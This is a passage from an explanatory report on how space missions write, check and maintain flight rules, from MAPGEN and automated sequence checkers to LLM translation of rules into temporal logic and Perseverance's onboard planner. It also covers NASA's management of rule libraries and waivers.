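| Users could not state preferences about the whole plan, such as leaving extra charge in the battery | Combine the preferences into an overall score and use it to guide the search |
| Users could not work for a while on a plan that broke a rule | Isolate the inconsistent part, or let users switch rules off and on |
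| Users could not limit what the planner changed | Let them protect a period of the day or a set of activities |
| MAPGEN could not answer questions about trade-offs | Report what the team would have to drop for a longer drive, or show several different plans |

Before the mission, the developers had designed a way to switch rules off, but they never had the chance to build it. MAPGEN needed the plan to be consistent at all times because it could not work out an activity's permitted range in a plan that contained a contradiction. Keeping the plan consistent protected users from mistakes, but it also prevented them from making the plan temporarily unacceptable while working towards a better one.

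The developers extended a research version of the Constraint Editor to handle preferred times. A scientist could specify a "sweet spot", the best time or range of times within the permitted window, and the value of a plan fell steadily as the activity moved away from it. If a spectrometer reading had to start between 10:00 and 15:00 but noon was best, a start at noon could score 1. A start at 11:00 or 13:30 would then score 0.5 if the score fell to zero at both ends of the window. The original editor treated all three times as equally good.

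When there are several preferences, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose one plan scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three observations, and another scores 0.6 on each. The first has the higher total, 1.9 against 1.8. But if plans are judged by their lowest score, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.1. The scientists could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which plan to choose.

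Bresina, Khatib and McGann used the total in a test on 500 artificial planning problems, each with 40 activities to fit between 10:00 and 16:00. When the activities were short, the planner produced noticeably better plans by taking preferred times into account. This benefit fell sharply when the maximum length of an activity rose from 500 seconds to 1,500. Done one at a time, the 40 activities would take about 3.1 hours on average with the shorter limit and 8.7 hours with the longer one, so they could no longer all fit into the six hours. Priorities, by contrast, became more useful as the day filled up.

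This result is discouraging for rover planning, because the scientists deliberately requested more activities than would fit. When there is little room to move activities, the planner can do little to meet preferred times, and deciding what to leave out is harder. The test may understate the value of preferences on a real mission, though, because it did not include crowded days of short activities, where the researchers thought their method might do better.

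Users also wanted to advise the planner on how to change a plan. In retrospective slides on MAPGEN, NASA Ames Research Center (2013) lists some advice that is easy to write as constraints, such as keeping three activities and never doing two others together. The advice to move atmospheric observations in preference to geology has only question marks beside it. Another example is to do an activity only if 20 units of energy are left after all the other geology goals. NASA Ames suggests approximating this with preferences and a "phantom action" that uses up energy at the end of the plan. The Remote Agent's developers had done something similar when they kept the camera on by simulating a broken switch.

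## Checking command sequences against flight rules by machine

MAPGEN applied flight rules to activities, such as taking a picture. Engineers then had to turn each activity into commands, and the resulting sequence could break a rule even if the plan was acceptable, for instance by sending two commands too close together. Mission teams therefore also check the finished command sequences. Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues write in *Automated Constraint Checking of Spacecraft Command Sequences* (1994) that doing this by hand is often tedious and expensive. At JPL, they designed software that lets operators write the rules and models of how the spacecraft responds to commands, then checks the sequences automatically.

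JPL now has a program called FRESH (Flight Rule Evaluation Script Helper) for the simpler part of this job. It examines the text of a sequence without running it, like the tools that underline likely mistakes while a programmer types.

### Three patterns that fit most rules

JPL says three patterns are enough to check nearly every flight rule at least partly. The examples here come from *Checking Flight Rules with TraceContract*, for which Barringer, Havelund and colleagues collected eight rules from three NASA missions to the Moon.

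| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Never send command X in condition C | Never switch on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C |
| Never send X with certain arguments in condition C | Never command a change from Sun-pointing mode straight to the "DB2" fine-pointing mode |
| Never send X within a set time of command Z in condition C | Never send an attitude-control command within one second of changing the attitude-control mode |

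An argument is a value sent with a command, such as the name of the new mode. Commands and arguments are easy for a computer to check but tiring for a person. The conditions are harder for a computer to check, and the programming becomes much more complicated when a condition covers rare cases.

### A timing rule in five lines

An invented timing rule is "Do not send VALVE_OPEN within 90 seconds after PUMP_ON." Its rationale is that the pump needs 90 seconds to reach full speed. An engineer writes a five-line sequence and later moves the fourth command 30 seconds earlier.

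| Line | Command | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HEATER_OFF | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| 2 | PUMP_ON | 10:01:00 | 10:01:00 |
| 3 | TAKE_PICTURE | 10:02:00 | 10:02:00 |
| 4 | VALVE_OPEN | 10:02:45 | 10:02:15 |
| 5 | SPECTRUM_START | 10:05:00 | 10:05:00 |

The program compares the time *v* of every VALVE_OPEN with the time *p* of every earlier PUMP_ON, and reports a violation if *v* − *p* is less than 90 seconds. The gap is 105 seconds in the first version of the sequence, which passes, and 75 seconds in the second, which fails by 15 seconds.

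Now suppose the engineer deletes line 2 by mistake. The program finds no PUMP_ON to compare with the valve command, so it passes the sequence, even though opening the valve with the pump off is presumably worse than opening it a few seconds early. The English sentence prohibits only opening the valve too soon after the pump is turned on, but the rationale implies that the pump must be running at full speed whenever the valve opens.

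A real rule from Barringer and colleagues has a similar difficulty. It requires operators to turn on a radio amplifier 300 seconds before the modulator that feeds it, because the amplifier needs that long to warm up. Their test has two states. In the first, the amplifier is off, and any command to turn on the modulator is an error. A command to turn on the amplifier moves the test to the second state, where turning on the modulator is an error until the 300 seconds have passed. A command to turn off the amplifier returns the test to the first state.

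The English rule doesn't mention turning the amplifier off. The programmers had to work out from the rationale, or from their own knowledge, that this restarts the wait. They also had to decide whether to allow a wait of exactly 300 seconds. The published test reports it as an error, although most readers of the English rule would probably accept it.

### Static checks, traces and simulations

FRESH is a static checker. It checks each sequence separately, using the times written in it, and doesn't simulate what happens when the sequence runs. FRESH can't compare PUMP_ON with VALVE_OPEN if they are in separate sequences that run in parallel. If one sequence tells the spacecraft to start the pump, wait for a self-test to finish and then open the valve, the text doesn't state how much time will pass between the two commands. JPL advises teams whose spacecraft work in either of these ways to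 use some of the patterns with care or not at all.

A trace is a list of events in the order they happen. TraceContract, a tool for writing tests on traces, goes through the list and tracks what has happened so far, as the amplifier test does. The events can be planned commands, predictions from a model or a recording from a working spacecraft.

A tool that checks a trace can also detect when a required event never happened. In one demonstration, Barringer and colleagues gave TraceContract four events: a command to stop driving, a command to take a picture, and two reports that the stop command had succeeded. TraceContract found two errors, the repeated success report and the missing report for the picture command.

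NASA used a checker built with TraceContract throughout the mission of LADEE, a spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust. LADEE's command sequences had no loops or conditional branches, so each sequence could run in only one way, and the checker could treat it as an execution trace before the spacecraft ran it.

The result of a check depends on which events are in the trace. Two of the eight published rules rely on status reports from the spacecraft, which a list of planned commands doesn't contain. On such a list, the test for the −20 °C rule always passes, because no report of a low temperature appears. Another rule gives the spacecraft 30 minutes to turn towards the Sun. The test for this rule always fails if the list includes the command to turn, because no confirmation of the turn appears.

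A test can also give the wrong result because of the state the spacecraft was in before the trace began. One rule prohibits firing the main thrusters in fine-pointing mode, but its test applies only after a command to enter that mode appears in the trace. If yesterday's sequence left the spacecraft in fine-pointing mode, today's sequence could fire the thrusters and still pass. The amplifier test assumes that the amplifier is off at the start, so it would give a false alarm if yesterday's sequence had left the amplifier on.

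Checking some rules requires simulating how the spacecraft and its surroundings will respond to commands. Barringer and colleagues give the example of a rule against pointing an instrument at the Sun. A command to turn the spacecraft specifies only the final direction, and the instrument might sweep across the Sun on the way, so software has to calculate the path of the turn and the Sun's position during it.

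Teams often combine modelling with a trace check. *Software for Sequencing Spacecraft Actions*, in Tech Briefs, describes SEQ_GEN, a JPL program that generates a sequence, predicts its effects and warns of broken rules. The GRAIL team, whose mission mapped the Moon's gravity, ran dozens of further checks on the file of predicted events, according to Tech Briefs.

The most detailed simulations run the actual flight software. NASA JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025) describes SSim, which uses Perseverance's flight software to predict how the rover will respond in a simulated Martian landscape. Some missions have no such tool. FRESH's documentation refers teams with complex timing rules to a JPL software library that can simulate a spacecraft's state, but NASA JPL's *Teamtools Studio Seq* calls the library's simulation engine "fairly modest" and suitable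 only for relatively simple cases.

| Check | Works from | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The text of one sequence | Forbidden commands and arguments, and gaps between written times | Parallel sequences, and times that depend on what happens during the run |
| Trace | A list of events in time order | Wrong order, forbidden modes, missing responses | Events and earlier states that are not in the list |
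| Simulation | Commands and a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings | Effects such as position and pointing | Effects that the model omits or gets wrong |

Simulation covers the most but depends on a good model, which Opportunity's drivers lacked for the kind of ground where the rover got stuck. A simulation of one day might also have missed Spirit's memory failure, which built up over months.

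### The 20 to 50 rules left for people

JPL describes FRESH as a filter. A mission may have thousands of rules, but often only about 20 to 50 still need a person's attention after FRESH has run. For a mission with 2,000 rules, that is 1 to 2.5 percent.

FRESH can do much of this reduction without understanding the spacecraft's situation. If a rule prohibits a command under some condition and today's sequences don't include that command, FRESH can clear the rule without checking the condition. The remaining rules mostly involve a command that the team wants to send and a condition that FRESH cannot evaluate. JPL's examples of such conditions are whether the spacecraft is in safe mode and whether some strange, very rare event happened today. The operators usually know the answer at once, but a programmer might need weeks to write code that finds it reliably.

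The filter relies on the rule naming every relevant command. If a software update added a command called VALVE_TEST that also opened the valve, FRESH would clear the invented pump rule for a sequence that contained only VALVE_TEST. Someone would have to notice that the rule needed to include the new command.

Other missions have divided the work similarly. The checking tool for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter performed more than 50 checks, but Tech Briefs reports that some only summarised data for a person to inspect.

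FRESH supports Europa Clipper and NISAR, an Earth-observing radar satellite. JPL lists Mars 2020, the Perseverance mission, as "prototype only", so the figure of 20 to 50 should not be taken as a measurement from daily rover operations. The fourth entry on the list, DemoSat, is a fictional spacecraft that JPL invented to demonstrate its tools.

Perseverance's operators also have Tower, a program JPL first wrote for Perseverance and Curiosity. NASA JPL's *Tower* explains that the program can check rules itself or combine results from FRESH, SEQ_GEN and SSim. Each check gives one of four results: passed, flagged, violated or information only. If two of a rule's three checks pass and the third is flagged, Tower flags the whole rule.

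Tower's designers also planned for mistakes in the checks, many of which are written by engineers who aren't expert programmers. If one check crashes, the others continue, and Tower marks the affected rule for a person to examine. Tower's report lists every rule in the mission's dictionary, including those that no program checked, so operators won't mistake a broken check for a pass.

This protects against code that crashes but not against code that runs and gives the wrong answer. Barringer and colleagues print a check for the rule about thrusters and fine pointing, written in MATLAB, which earlier missions used for this purpose. As printed, the check stops one entry before the end of the command log, so it would miss a thruster firing on the last line unless every log ended with a harmless entry. JPL's basic practice for Tower is to test each check on at least one sequence that should pass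 and one that should fail. That would expose this error only if the failing example happened to end with the thruster command.

### Translating rules into tests

On many missions, systems engineers write the rules in prose, programmers turn them into code, and both groups then verify the result, which can be slow. *Spacecraft command verification* describes a checker for the aerospace company TRW that would have taken an estimated 36 man-months to write by conventional methods. Its developers built and tested it in three months by expressing the constraints as rules in an artificial intelligence system. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 36 man-months are labour and the three months are elapsed time.

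TraceContract was meant to give both groups a notation they could read, although its users still had to know the programming language Scala. Even its expert developers left out part of a rule. The rule requires the spacecraft to turn to the Sun within 30 minutes and stay pointed at it, but the published test passes as soon as the spacecraft reports that it is pointing at the Sun. The test would not detect the spacecraft drifting away a minute later.

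In three studies from 2026, researchers tried to automate the translation by having large language models write formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. None of the studies used flight rules, but *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used similar material, 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when it has lost its orientation. Experts had translated 76 of these by hand and judged that the other three contained nothing to test.

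When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a translation, it got 27 of the 76 right. They then added a dictionary that linked the engineers' terms to variables in the software, and templates with separate fields for the operating mode, condition, timing and action. With both, GPT-4o got 67 right, but it also produced formulas for the three requirements that should have had none. Without the dictionary it got 53 right, and without the templates it got 41.

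One requirement shows why the templates mattered. If the satellite loses its navigation signal for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode, it must switch to its star tracker immediately. A competing method left out the 12.8 seconds and translated "immediately" as "eventually", so a satellite that waited an hour to switch would satisfy its formula.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models on 15 requirements from software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. The share correct on the first attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2.

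The models did worst on a requirement that allowed manual override except in two conditions, which only 17 percent of the formulas expressed correctly. GPT 5-mini wrote one like this:

always ((*a* ∧ ¬*e* ∧ ¬*h*) → next *p*)

Here *a* means that automatic control is selected, *e* and *h* are the two exceptions, and *p* means that override is permitted. The formula requires the system to permit override when neither exception applies. But if *e* is true, the part before the arrow is false, and logic counts the whole statement as true whatever the value of *p*. A system that permitted override during an exception would therefore pass. The formula lacks the other half of the requirement:

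always ((*e* ∨ *h*) → ¬*p*)

Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas that a system could satisfy while violating the requirement, and 32 that left out part of the English text. FRESH's patterns may be easier to translate than the override requirement because they already specify what is forbidden. Stronger models have come out since this test, so the error rates may now be lower.

Errors that make a test too lenient are more dangerous than errors that make it too strict. If a test is too strict, it stops a good sequence and an engineer investigates, but a test that is too lenient gives the same results as a correct one until someone writes a sequence that breaks the rule.

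### Using disagreements between translations

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find translation errors without a correct answer to compare with. Two language models, each run with two settings, write four versions of a formula. Software converts the versions into state machines and finds traces that some versions accept and others reject. One of the models then judges whether the English text allows each trace, and both models revise their formulas in response.

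This method got 96.4 and 100 percent right on two sets of short requirements from which the researchers had removed ambiguous examples. Long texts were much harder to interpret. The four first attempts had the same meaning 86.7 percent of the time for a set of robot instructions that averaged nine words, but 25 percent of the time for sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words. Flight rules range from a single line to several pages, so results on short examples are a poor guide to how well the method would handle the longer rules.

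After revision, the method produced 106 usable formulas for the driving law. For each, the researchers took one of the shortest traces that the formula rejected and asked people whether it broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84 percent. This test can detect formulas that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient, because nobody examined the traces that the formulas accepted. The proportion of correct formulas could therefore be well below 84 percent.

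When translations of a rule give different results, a mission could ask the engineer who wrote the rule, instead of a language model, which result is right. Suppose one translation of the invented pump rule only prohibits opening the valve too soon after PUMP_ON, while another requires the pump to have been running for 90 seconds. The first would allow a sequence that opens the valve with no PUMP_ON, and the second would reject it. The engineer could say at once that this sequence is unacceptable, and the team could then correct both the English rule and the test.

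### Conditions missing from the rule list

Comparing translations of a rule helps only if someone has written the rule. In the five-line sequence, the camera takes a picture one minute after the pump starts. If the pump's vibration blurs pictures and no rule mentions it, the first version of the sequence passes every check. Tower's report would have no row for the missing rule, so it would look the same as a report on an acceptable sequence. The Remote Agent's testers faced the same limit when they checked plans against the planner's own model.

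A simulation can help people notice such a problem if it includes the relevant effect and someone looks at the result. But the software raises an alarm only if a programmer has specified what counts as unacceptable. Human reviewers can object to things nobody has specified, and they may know things the planner didn't.

Both kinds of review took place in December 2025, when Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. The rover's drivers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that ground-level pictures, which Claude had not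 seen, gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had. Unless someone turned the drivers' reason for this change into a rule, a later route with the same weakness could pass the same automatic checks.

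## Keeping a rule library correct as conditions change

Before a driver's written reason becomes a rule, other people have to agree to it and enter it in their tools. Years later, they have to decide whether it still makes sense. NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006) describes how the space shuttle and space station teams organised this work.

### From change request to rule book

Engineers responsible for a spacecraft system proposed most rules. Payload customers, flight surgeons, programme managers and specialists in orbital mechanics proposed others. The proposer sent a change request to the flight directors, who lead mission control during a flight. A flight director chose the people who had to review it, and a book manager worked their comments into the text. If the rule covered every flight, a flight rules board and then a board for the whole shuttle programme had to approve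 the change. The book manager then published a notice listing the pages to replace.

Rules for a single flight went into a separate annex, which followed a timetable counted back from launch:

| Months before launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 | The book manager starts to assemble the annex |
| 7 | Preliminary edition |
| 4 | Basic edition, after which every change needs formal approval |
| 3 | A review meeting settles written objections |
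| 2 | Revised edition for simulations |
| 1 | Final edition goes to the programme board |

Flight rules could still change after their final edition. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007), for the flight STS-117, became final on 22 February, and by 4 June NASA had issued three notices of changes to it. Even during a flight, the flight director and the mission management team could together approve a new rule, which the book manager afterwards added to an "as flown" edition for the archive.

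A rule in a flight's annex applied only to that flight. But teams often prepared for a new mission by copying and editing constraints from a completed one, so a useful rule could survive for several flights before anyone proposed it for the generic book. Barreiro and colleagues describe how this might happen with a rule about switching off hand-held radios before spacewalks. Over several missions, the number and type of radios change, and so does the procedure for switching them off. When the team eventually makes the rule generic, somebody has to decide which details belonged only to the earlier flights. A generic rule that named two particular radios would not cover a third added later.

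### What went wrong in 2010

Barreiro and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Ames and Johnson centres, found the existing process slow and prone to errors. Rule writers drafted the rules in Microsoft Word, sent them round by email and merged the versions by hand. The team designed a program called ConFRM (Constraint and Flight Rule Management) to replace this process.

One fault was that different groups wrote constraints on the same subject and kept them in separate documents. If one group adds a radio to the station's amateur radio rule, for example, the people who schedule the crew's time may not hear about it, and the matching crew activity will still cover only the old radios. The flight control team often found such inconsistencies late in its preparations.

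ConFRM let authors link each constraint to related constraints, hazard reports, and descriptions of the spacecraft's commands and telemetry. When someone changed a constraint, the program listed the others that might need changing. It could also suggest links, such as between a new generic rule and the one-flight rule it came from. A person still had to decide whether each listed constraint was now wrong.

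Another fault was that controllers configured their software by hand. If a rule required them to act when a temperature exceeded 60 °C, for example, a controller had to read the rule, find the right telemetry measurement and type the limit into the monitoring program. If a later edition lowered the limit to 55 °C and nobody updated the program, the temperature could reach 57 °C without setting off an alarm, even though the rule book was correct.

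In ConFRM, an author could attach the number to the measurement and export it to the monitoring software, so the printed rule and the alarm would come from the same stored value. Authors could also describe activities formally and export the descriptions to a planning program.

Structured limits also make some contradictions easy to find. If one rule requires a tank to stay above 10 °C while a shuttle is docked and another requires it to stay below 5 °C, a computer can detect that no temperature satisfies both. It can also find gaps, as in a table that classifies readings up to 40 °C as normal and readings from 45 °C as dangerous but leaves out those in between. ConFRM's designers planned such checks for rules with formal content. For rules in ordinary prose, the program could only use labels such as the mission phase to pick out pairs that a person should compare.

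The third fault was missing context. The documents generally left out how a constraint originated and the full reasons of everyone with a stake in it, so staff struggled to judge the constraint when conditions changed. ConFRM kept old versions of each constraint, with their authors, dates and comments, and could display the differences between any two. It saved a version whenever a constraint moved between its four stages: draft, open for wider review, approved for use, and retired. Staff could consult retired constraints but not use them in operations. Each constraint also had a permanent identifier, because its name could change and it might not receive a number until late in the process.

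By August 2010 the team had built a prototype of each feature but had not combined them in one application. It planned to deliver a preliminary version that September. There seems to be no public account of flight controllers using ConFRM or a successor, or of either one reducing errors. The designers' description of the faults is therefore better evidence than their remedy, which may never have been tested in operations.

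### Why the reason matters

Even a perfect record of a rule's versions would not help much if it left out why the rule existed. The STS-117 annex shows how a team used a recorded reason to revise a rule. The generic rule on landing sites required controllers to avoid certain approaches where feasible, because a shuttle breaking up during descent could injure people on the ground. In June 2007 NASA changed the list of approaches for that one flight, after engineers had updated their risk analysis and population map and the estimated overall risk of re-entry had fallen by about 15 percent.

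For one runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the new list covered approaches that passed between 335 and 637 nautical miles to one side. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone when they would need to change, but the explanatory text gives the method for calculating them. NASA had accepted the riskiest of the usual approaches to Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and controllers were to avoid approaches elsewhere that exceeded that risk. Anyone with a newer population map could repeat the calculation.

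Sometimes the reason for a rule disappears. The shuttle's 1988 launch criteria, reprinted in the National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*, prohibited launch if the sea where the booster rockets would land was too rough or visibility there was below 1.5 nautical miles. The recorded reason was "mandatory recovery for assessment of solid rocket redesign". A leaking booster joint had destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and engineers wanted to examine the redesigned boosters after each flight.

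Suppose that, years later, the engineers have examined dozens of boosters and are satisfied with the new design. On launch day the weather at the pad is good, but the waves in the recovery area are over the limit.

A team that has only the prohibition can obey it and lose a launch day, or it can guess what the rule was for. The limit might protect the crews of the recovery ships or have something to do with rescuing the astronauts. If the team guesses that the limit is for safety, it will postpone launches unnecessarily. If it guesses that the rule is obsolete, it may be right, but it would have guessed the same about a rule that still mattered.

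A team that knows the reason for the prohibition can ask the booster engineers whether they still need every booster back. If they don't, that reason no longer applies. NASA would still prefer calm seas, because it also reused the boosters and losing a pair would be expensive. But this would be a preference rather than a constraint, and the managers could weigh it against the cost of a delay.

The recorded reason shows whom to ask about a rule and what to ask them. But it may not be the only reason (the amateur radio rule had two), so the people who review a new rule should also review its retirement.

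### Waivers as evidence of priorities

A rule usually protects one thing without indicating how much that thing matters compared with others. When operators approve a waiver, they have to choose between that thing and another, and their choice is evidence of which they care about more.

The best evidence comes from exceptions that a team has worked out in advance and explained. Under the 1988 flight rules, a shuttle normally needed a cloud ceiling of at least 8,000 feet and several miles of visibility to land. One exception applied after a main engine failure, when the crew might have to keep the remaining engines running with their automatic shutdown limits switched off. The rule writers considered running the engines this way more dangerous than landing with no visibility, provided two kinds of navigation aid were working at the landing site. If only one kind was working, the crew needed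 a ceiling of 10,000 feet and five miles of visibility. Another exception allowed a landing attempt in fairly poor weather if the crew would otherwise certainly have to ditch at sea and the landing had a reasonable chance of success.

A later team could use these exceptions to work out much of the writers' ranking of dangers. It could also see that the ranking depended on the equipment at the runway, which a general statement such as "safety comes before weather limits" would have left out.

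A waiver approved during an emergency is harder to interpret. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule was carrying astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station when its thrusters began to fail. According to Slashdot's *Starliner's Space Station Flight Was 'Wilder' Than We Thought*, which quotes an interview with Wilmore, the flight rules required the crew to turn back because an approach could endanger the station as well as the capsule. Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station* reports that NASA waived the rules after two failures. Two more thrusters then failed, and Wilmore could no longer move the capsule forwards. Controllers reset thrusters remotely and recovered enough of them for the capsule to dock. According to SpaceQ, NASA's investigators later counted five failures during the approach, four of which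 the team reversed.

The waiver shows that NASA was willing to continue towards the station with less protection against losing control than the rules required, but not why. Controllers may have wanted to complete the mission, or they may have thought that retreating was also dangerous, since a capsule needs thrusters to return to Earth. Wilmore came to doubt that the capsule could get home, but the waiver was approved before the later failures, so that concern may not have been the reason for it. Learning the controllers' priorities from this decision would require knowing their reasons as well as the outcome.

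Obeying a rule can also reveal an unwritten priority. In NASA's *Flight Director Fables*, the former flight director Wayne Hale retells a story about Gemini 8, which began spinning in orbit in 1966. The crew stopped the spin with thrusters meant for re-entry, and the rules then called for an immediate return to Earth. The flight director, John Hodge, brought the crew down. His managers were reportedly furious, because the situation was stable and he could have telephoned them first. Hale warns that the story is probably not accurate, but new flight directors learned from it to consult management before any critical action that could wait, whatever the flight rules required.

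### When waivers become routine

Each waiver that ends well makes the next one easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, called this process the normalisation of deviance. A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. If breaking a limit has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time, a team that breaks it ten times still has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of avoiding one. If it does, many of its members may believe that the limit was too strict.

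After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators blamed "cultural traits and organizational practices detrimental to safety" that had developed at NASA over many years (quoted in NASA, 2006). Foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights without destroying a vehicle, and managers had come to treat the foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem.

Starliner's thrusters had also performed worse than expected on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, before NASA launched a crew, Scientific American reports. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NASA's investigation described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant". The waiver may still have been the right decision, since the controllers had only risky options once Starliner was close to the station. They were in that position partly because managers had earlier accepted a problem that nobody fully understood.

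As a safeguard, the people responsible for a requirement can review each departure from it. For requirements that affect several organisations at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, NASA (2021) requires approval from the project, its technical authorities and the head of the engineering branch responsible for the requirement, among others. Teams could also review any rule they have waived several times. They should change the limit if it is too strict and stop approving waivers if the hazard is real.

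### Fewer rules or more

Every rule takes effort to maintain. At Johnson, representatives of many organisations had to review each document, and much of their work went into enforcing formats and reconciling versions. A larger library also has more rules that can conflict with each other. JPL describes checking all of a mission's rules by hand as nearly impossible in the time operators have to plan a set of commands. In one of the anomalies that Lutz and Mikulski studied, people didn't follow a rule because they had overlooked it.

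Rules can also reduce the science a mission can do, as they did on Spirit after its memory failure. The total loss is hard to measure because scientists who know about a limit may never request the observations it rules out.

A rule can preserve knowledge after the people who had it leave. Keyser says that reviewing the Apollo rules helped managers keep a consistent approach from one mission to the next. Writing the rules also settled who had the authority to act. Keyser thought that failing to act in time because responsibilities were unclear could be as disastrous as taking the wrong action.

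Lack of use is also a poor reason to retire a rule, because some rules cover rare events. A rule about a double failure may go unused for twenty years and still be the most valuable rule in the library on the day it applies. Better reasons are that the hardware has gone, the software has changed or the people who asked for the rule no longer need it. A team can establish this only if it knows what the rule was for.

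The two sides conflict less when software checks the rules. A thousand prohibitions that a program can test reliably take up far less of an operator's attention than fifty pages of prose that everyone must remember. Teams that want a smaller library would do best to start with the prose, by removing duplicates and turning simple limits into automatic checks.

No rule library covers every case, and the shuttle's launch criteria allowed for this. After pages of limits on cloud, wind and lightning, they included a "good sense rule". Under it, the launch weather officer had to report any other hazardous conditions even when the weather broke none of the limits, and the launch director could stop the countdown.

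## Telling newer autonomous spacecraft what operators want

The shuttle's good sense rule relied on a person watching the weather until launch. Nobody can watch over a distant spacecraft like that, and some newer spacecraft choose whether and when to carry out their activities. Their operators don't know exactly what the spacecraft will do, so they have to approve a range of possible plans instead of a single command sequence.

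*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-year JPL study of this change. Operators of a conventional spacecraft can predict its state from the command sequence they sent, and if the returned data match the prediction, they can be confident that all went well. An onboard planner responds to conditions, so a slightly colder morning can lead to a very different plan that still does what the operators asked. The planner can also mask faults. For example, it may reschedule activities around a weakening power supply, and operators who check only whether the spacecraft met its goals may not notice.

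### From commands to goals

JPL designed an earlier system, the Mission Data System, to let operators state goals instead of commands. In *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*, Barrett, Knight and colleagues define a goal as a constraint on part of the spacecraft's state over a period of time. In their example, an operator asks for ten minutes of data transmission, starting 6,000 seconds after a reference time. The transmitter works only when it is warm, so the software adds a goal to keep it between 10 and 20 °C and another to keep the heater on. The model allows 100 to 900 seconds for warming up, so the heater must start between 5,100 and 5,900 seconds after the reference time.

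The operator didn't have to mention the heater because an engineer had already written down that the transmitter needs it.

### Earth Observing-1

The Earth Observing-1 satellite ran its own planner from the mid-2000s until NASA shut the satellite down in 2017. JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software looked for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images, and its planner, CASPER, could then schedule another observation.

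To find the constraints, the developers showed specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems the commands that the software would issue and asked what could go wrong. For each hazard, they considered safeguards in the ground procedures, the planner's model, the program that carried out the plan and the satellite's existing fault protection. For example, turning with the instrument covers open could expose the instruments to the Sun. The planner scheduled turns for when the covers were closed, the program that carried out the plan blocked a turn if they were open, and the satellite's Sun monitor provided a last defence. Another layer could therefore contain a condition that the planner's model lacked, but only if somebody had thought of the hazard.

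In 2007, engineers proposed putting CASPER on Spirit and Opportunity, but the proposal failed, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Mars rovers followed fixed schedules for another 16 years.

### What Perseverance's operators send

Perseverance's onboard planner took control of the rover's schedule on 5 October 2023. Until then, a master sequence started each block of commands at a fixed time. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators used conservative models because they could not predict how much time and energy activities would need on Mars. The rover often finished early and sat idle.

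Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, show the same activities in both forms:

| Activity | Old master sequence | Plan file for the onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | Start at 11:54:30, clean up at 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30; expected to take 53 minutes; needs a warm mast and camera |
| Drive | Start at 13:12:34, clean up at 15:10:21 | After remote science; needs warm motors; not during a relay session |
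| Images after the drive | Start at 15:19:50, clean up at 15:53:54 | After the drive; not alongside remote science |

The master sequence reserved about 71 minutes for 53 minutes of science. If the science started at 11:54:30 and took as long as expected, it would end at 12:47:30. The planner could then start the drive up to 25 minutes earlier than the master sequence would, as long as the motors were warm.

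The plan file also gives each activity a priority and a prediction of the power and data it will use. One activity can depend on the outcome of another, for example starting only if the other succeeded. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists the battery limits that operators set: a minimum charge, a maximum charge, and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. Operators can mark activities as optional, so the planner includes them only if there are enough resources.

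### How the planner places and drops activities

The planner schedules one activity at a time. It starts with the period in which the operators allow the activity to run, then removes any times that would break a limit on power, battery charge or the number of sequences running at once. It also removes times that conflict with the activity's dependencies. If any times remain, it places the activity and moves on to the next. It never moves an activity it has already placed, because a full search would take too long on a 133-megahertz processor shared with about 90 other tasks.

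Suppose observations A and B each take an hour and both need the mast. A can start any time from 10:00 to 12:00, but B must start by 10:30. If the planner considers A first, it may place A at 10:00, which leaves no time for B. Moving A to 11:00 would make room for both, but the planner won't do this. The operators can avoid the problem by having the planner consider the less flexible observation first, so they need to know how the planner searches as well as what they want.

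A second program runs the schedule and checks it about once a second. It can start a later activity early if the rover is idle, or delay an activity that isn't ready and drop it if the delay becomes too long. The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, and when an activity is dropped, fails, or ends well before or after its expected time. In the first year, making a new schedule took an average of six seconds.

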